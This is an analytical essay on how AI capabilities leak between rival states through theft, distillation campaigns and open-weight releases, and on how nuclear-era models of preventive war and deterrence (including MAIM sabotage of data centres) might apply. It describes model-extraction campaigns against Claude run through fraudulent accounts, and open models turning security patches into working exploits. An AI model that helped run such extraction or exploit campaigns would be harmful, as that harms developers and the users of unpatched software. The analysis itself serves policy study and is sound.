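In the best-documented case, American prosecutors in 2024 charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, he began copying files in May 2022, and Google did not discover his links to those companies until December 2023, even though it had direct access to its own records. An outside government would find such theft even harder to detect, since a rival that suddenly adopts a new method may have thought of it independently.

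Stolen plans were often of limited use to nuclear programmes that lacked experienced engineers. This lack may be less of an obstacle in AI, because a model can do some of the engineering. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure and advance its research on model design, and that another company, SenseTime, used it to launch and monitor training runs. The allegations don't establish how much time this saved either company.

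### Who accuses whom of distillation

Distillation is routine. As Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee, AI companies distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies that covertly distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

Just Security traces the allegations to 2024, when Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Some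 of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors.

The US government then took up the accusation in a White House memo of 23 April, which blamed mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described distillation as central to how these companies build models and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They did not claim that the government directed it. Whether it did affects how well the formal models apply, because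 they treat B as a single actor that both acquires the weapon and decides how to use it.

Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies. It gives volumes for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
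| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic had earlier told American lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign produced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. The two periods only partly overlap, so the difference does not show how much Anthropic had missed at first.

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A month later, anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that no public technical evidence confirms this, and that similar outputs do not prove that one company trained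 on another's answers. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the American agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, and Anthropic also cites the distillation campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Anthropic has published detailed descriptions and counts, but outsiders cannot check them without its account records. The advisory from three government agencies makes it more likely that large campaigns took place. It is much less clear how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic reports that, in its own research,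 distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The accused companies could therefore have gained substantially, but their actual gain also depends on what they could have achieved without the data.

### How long distillation stays hidden

The developer runs the model that its rival is copying, so the developer can see the rival's requests. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can thus follow the leader closely, but its progress depends on continued access.

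Developers can restrict that access. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early evidence shows its new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. The article's sources say the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defences they considered weaker. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. So the speed of distillation depends largely on how well the least protected leading model is defended.

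Companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct collection. The developer sees only ordinary customers, while an intermediary saves and sells their conversations. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on records bought this way.

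Distillation can also reveal what the side doing it is working on. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. One customer, which Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese army, was analysing camera footage of a single person. Another was working with data from a Russian defence agency. The forwarding gave an American firm a view of work that the US government would normally need spies to see, much as the Khan network made its nuclear customers easier to watch.

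The three agencies also advise developers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Distillers then could not be sure what they had gained. The Next Web warns that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

### Open release and the measured lag

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the same capability on the same day. Rivals know about the release and can test the model themselves, but nobody can track all the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses that release is irreversible. Users can also remove the safeguards and run the model on private systems.

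Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by how long ago the best closed models reached the same level. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Individual comparisons are much less certain. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

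In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, based on two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks that each tested a specific cyber skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested them on a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model of about the same age. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

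AISI warns against drawing conclusions about non-cyber capabilities from its results. It also does not assume that open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on cyber tasks and one about six months older overall.

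The table adds other estimates from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source and date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General, from others' data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, two models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
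| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so they do not show a clear trend. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private tests. If the same were true of Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months.

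Epoch AI's October figure is for GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released after allegedly distilling the cyber skills of leading American models. If Anthropic's account of that campaign is correct, distillation did not close the gap, though the gap might have been wider without it.

In the models, an average lag of four months corresponds to an arrival probability λ of 25 per cent per month, and a lag of seven months to about 14 per cent. However, a rival's first bomb ends a nuclear monopoly, whereas an open model provides only the capability that the leaders had several months earlier, and the leaders have usually advanced further by then.

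### Why a lag in scores is not a lag in military power

A rival that is four months behind on a test may be much closer or much further behind in what it can do in a war, partly because progress is uneven. If the leaders have just made a large advance, as they did on cyber tasks in April 2026, their four-month lead may include a capability that changes the outcome of an attack. At other times it may include nothing of military importance.

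An attacker may also need only an older capability. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. For this purpose, the existence of better models matters much less than whether the defender can install updates in time. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so they do not show how open or closed models would perform against a well-protected target.

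Hardware limits training and use in different ways. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about 2 points lower. A follower may therefore need far less hardware to reach a given level than the leader did. Running a single copy can also be cheap. At list prices, one of AISI's long attack simulations cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a state needs many chips to run thousands of copies at once for months, and test scores do not reflect how many chips it has.

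Armed forces also have to connect a model to sensors, weapons and secure networks, train people to use it and learn when to trust it. The Russian-linked hackers who stole the drone software still had to work out how it was built, and anyone who wants to copy the drone will need its parts. This work takes time for the leading side as well. If A's companies have the best models but its forces adopt them slowly, B could be ahead in the field by quickly putting a six-month-old open model to military use. Anyone can test an open model on the day of its release, but B's military use of it is usually secret, so A may know far more about the gap between the models than about the gap between the armies.

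## What the models predict for leaked AI capability

The models depend on how much A's chance of winning a war would fall if B had the weapon, and comparing test scores cannot measure that. None of the nuclear models was written for AI, so applying them to a stolen or copied AI system is an extrapolation with invented numbers, except where a named author makes the argument. The table shows what each quantity would stand for.

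| In the models | For AI | Why the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in A's chance of winning | The military effect of B having an equally good system | Nobody has measured it, and A's next system may undo it |
| Arrival probability (λ) | The chance that B builds, steals, distils or downloads such a system in a given period | A's own security and release decisions partly determine it |
| Cost of arming (k) | What a theft or a distillation campaign costs B | It may be tiny compared with what B gains |
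| Observability (m and σ) | The chance that A notices a theft, or learns how far B has got in using the system | A may find out only afterwards |
| Costs of war (cA and cB) | The damage from fighting a rival that has AI and perhaps nuclear weapons | It may exceed any gain from keeping a lead |
| Decisive war | An attack that ends B's AI work for good | Copies survive elsewhere |

The models also assume a single decision-maker, which fits AI poorly because companies make many of the decisions that determine λ. A company that published its best AI model would immediately end its country's lead in that capability.

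### Before and after a theft

In Bas and Coe's model of a monopoly, A has no reason to attack once B has the weapon. If stolen weights gave B the full military benefit at once, A would discover the theft too late to prevent B from gaining that benefit. The danger of war would come earlier, while A suspected that B was about to steal the weights.

Better security is a better answer to that suspicion than war. Bas and Coe treat λ as beyond either side's control, but A's companies hold the weights and can guard them better. In the monopoly example, A attacks if λ is 10 per cent but not if better security cuts it to 5. At 2 per cent, peace would be worth up to 17.5 to A, compared with 15 for war, so A would do better to pay for the security than to fight unless the security cost more than the difference. But security doesn't affect B's own research, so it removes the reason for war only if theft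 accounts for most of λ.

A may also have time to act after a theft, because B still has to find hardware and adapt its forces. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to integrate artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. A theft would then resemble passing the first of the two stages in the model of a watched programme. In that model's example, once A knows that B has reached the second stage, it attacks if B has more than a 14 per cent chance of finishing in each period. A would therefore attack on discovering the theft if B needed five periods on average to put the stolen system to use (a 20 per cent chance in each period), but would tolerate the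 theft if B needed ten (10 per cent).

Deterring theft is harder than deterring a nuclear programme. In Debs and Monteiro's example, the threat of attack kept B from arming if A had at least a 70 per cent chance of finding proof in time. Suppose A discovers 90 per cent of thefts, but half of those only after B is already using the system. A then has only a 45 per cent chance of finding proof in time, which is below the 70 per cent it needs. Theft may also take fewer resources than a nuclear programme, which would mean a lower value of k in the model. If k were 0.01 instead of 0.08, A would need a 96 per cent chance of finding proof in time.

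With k at 0.01 and detection at 45 per cent, Debs and Monteiro's formula predicts an attack about 95 per cent of the time. Governments have not responded to AI theft in anything like this way. The most likely reason is that attacking a major power would cost far more than the example assumes. If the cost of an attack exceeds the discounted shift in power, the model predicts that B will arm openly and A will tolerate it. This is closer to what has happened with distillation, which American companies have answered with bans and accusations.

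### What an attack would buy

Whether fast diffusion gives A more reason to attack depends on what the attack would achieve. Suppose each period is a month, δ is 0.99, and the shift in power and the costs of war are the same as in the monopoly example. If B takes four months on average to match A, λ is 25 per cent. A decisive war is then worth 75 to A and peace is worth at most about 57, so A attacks. A would attack at any λ above about 1.3 per cent a month. At that threshold, B would take more than six years on average to match A.

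If an attack can only delay B, the result reverses. A strike that sets B back by four months is worth 0.3 × 3.9, or about 1.2 months' stake, and A would probably lose much more by openly attacking a major power. The faster AI capability spreads, the less delay A gets from destroying one copy, because B can restore its system from a backup or download an open model that is almost as good.

Chips and power plants can't be copied this way. If a strike destroyed four years' worth of B's hardware, it would be worth about ten times as much to A as the four-month delay. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but those attacks were part of a wider conflict, so they do not show that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

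If A regains its lead with a new system four months after a theft, A loses only about 1.2 months' stake, so preventing the theft can't be worth more than that. The theft would matter far more if B could use those four months to do something that A's next system could not reverse.

### When the follower attacks

A follower may also attack a leader that is about to pull away. The follower is then A, because it stands to lose, and the leader is B. This case resembles war before either side has the weapon.

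Leaks should make such a war less likely, because a follower that can copy the leader's system has less to fear. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a week before China. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, and China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good.

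*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. Rivals may keep pace through espionage, in which case the project gains little, or they may intervene militarily if espionage is impossible.

An example based on Bas and Coe's model suggests that intermediate cases are dangerous too. Suppose B has a 25 per cent chance in each period of building a decisive system that A could not build alone. If B alone had the system, A's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, but it would return to 0.6 if A copied the system. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. With these values and no spies, A attacks immediately.

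A would hold off attacking if its spies had more than a 16 per cent chance of copying the system in the same period that B finished it, but little chance later. If the spies would have the same chance in every later period, B would attack to protect its monopoly once that chance passed about 7 per cent. A can foresee this, so it holds off now only if its chance of copying the system at once is at least 40 per cent. Espionage therefore keeps the peace in this example only if it works very quickly, because slow espionage leaves A exposed for a while and gives B a reason to attack during that time.

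Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to make better use of the technology afterwards. Attacking American laboratories could then be counterproductive, and stealing their research would be a priority. By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game in which the runners-up in a race to superintelligence regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This shows that such an attack can make sense to players in an exercise, but they don't face the real consequences of their mistakes.

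### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. They argue that rivals would disable the project of any state that sought a monopoly through superintelligence, and that this prospect can deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival could covertly sabotage a training run, launch an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

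*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of mutual deterrence may emerge by default. It cites precedents such as American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such a regime has an advantage over an arms race because it slows down both sides.

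MAIM resembles Debs and Monteiro's deterrence, with sabotage in place of war. It needs much the same conditions, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. A threat of limited sabotage is easier to believe, because a gain of 1.2 months' stake might justify a cyberattack but not an air campaign. But B also loses only about 1.2 months' stake from a four-month setback, which may not be enough to make it give up.

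*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the proposal and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. It argues that the threat may not be credible, that intelligence on AI progress may be too unreliable, and that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate some of these problems. They want states to make data centres more transparent and to tell each other in advance how they would escalate. These measures help only if rivals accept the transparency, and Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections suggests that many will not.

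Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests tracking how states use their computing power. The most advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, and each can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could try to establish what a state does with most of its capacity. This would also limit how many copies of a stolen model the state could run in secret. But Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work.

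Leaks also reduce what sabotage can achieve. A state can stop a rival's project by wrecking its data centre, but it cannot recall copies of the model that have already leaked. If a third country has stolen the model, an attack on the original developer may give that country the lead.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. MAIM works only if they remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile attacks alone and would be dangerously unstable. RAND researchers tend to favour making projects harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

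In the models, resilience shortens the delay a strike causes, which makes strikes less attractive. A rival that feared permanent defeat would then have to either fight a large war or accept the situation. Between nuclear powers, acceptance seems much more likely, which favours resilience. The choice is less clear against a state that an attacker could defeat with few losses.

### RAND on preventive attack

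In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which states might fight over AGI. They found that the absolute probability of war was low, though war seemed more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Bas and Coe's results partly support this ranking, since their model predicts little fighting over a weapon whose effects nobody has seen, and nobody has yet shown what AGI would do in a war. Once one state had AGI, its effects would be easier to judge and the leader would have an actual monopoly to protect. But fast leaks would shorten that monopoly, so the leader would have to attack soon if it attacked at all.

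Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in RAND's analysis: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is inevitable. Most of these have counterparts in the formal models. The last resembles Levy's argument about the fear of a later war.

Clark also reports that the risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through a country's own economy and armed forces, which is different from spreading slowly to a rival. A follower has most to fear if the leader can turn AI into military power quickly while the follower cannot copy it. If the leader's forces adopt AI slowly, the follower has time to catch up even without theft.

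### Models of the race itself

Most formal work on AI races is about whether states will compete or cooperate, and it is hard to find a model in which one side can steal the system and the other can attack to prevent the theft. Several models are still relevant to leaks.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each state can improve its chance of winning by neglecting safety, at the risk of a disaster that harms every state. The race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Better information about a rival makes states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but compete harder and neglect safety more if they learn that they are close.

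Espionage reveals the gap between rivals and narrows it, so in this model it could easily increase the risk of a disaster. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, better detection helps keep the peace. A government that watches its rival more closely could therefore reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but it could also discover that the race is close and be tempted to cut corners on safety.

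*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two states that have agreed to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1 and a catastrophe has a value of 0. The chance that the first state to cheat wins the resulting race depends on how quickly the other notices. If winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, a state gains by cheating when its chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, is above 1/(0.9 × 2), or about 56 per cent. If the other state notices at once, that chance may be close to 50 per cent, and the agreement holds. Leaks could have a similar effect to fast detection, because a cheater gains less of a lead if its rival can steal the results.

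*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games by Fearon and Powell to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. The state tries to show that it won't use the advantage to threaten its rival's sovereignty. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If the rival could soon copy the system, it would have less need to trust the signal. Deliberately sharing the system could therefore reassure the rival more than a promise could, but the state could not take it back, and the same problem would return with its next system.

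Leaks to third parties may give the leading states a reason to cooperate. RAND's model of the race as a prisoner's dilemma suggests that states will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but AI has far more civilian uses, so controlling it would cost much more.

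### Would AI shift power enough?

Fearon doubts that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation nobody could test in advance. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a state from smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities. He compares war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker.

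If Fearon is right, the shift in power between nuclear-armed rivals is probably smaller than the combined costs of war. In that case, A would never start a decisive war over a leak, however large λ was. Fearon allows that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's command networks could greatly help conventional operations for a time. He also expects delays, because putting even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm into practice takes factories, training and thousands of small decisions.

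States without nuclear weapons lack the protection those weapons give. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Military AI could destabilize rivalries between these states as it spreads from the great powers. Bas and Coe argue that muskets did the same in New Zealand. An open model would reach both sides of a regional rivalry at once, so the danger would come mainly from differences in hardware and in how quickly each army could put the model to use.

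Leaders may attack even if Fearon is right. Mueller argues that their beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what it can actually do. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises in which participants advised on an American response to an AI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Bas and Coe's results partly conflict with this view, because doubt about what the next technology will do usually discourages an attack. A leak can remove that doubt, because a state that has copied a rival's system can test how powerful the system is.
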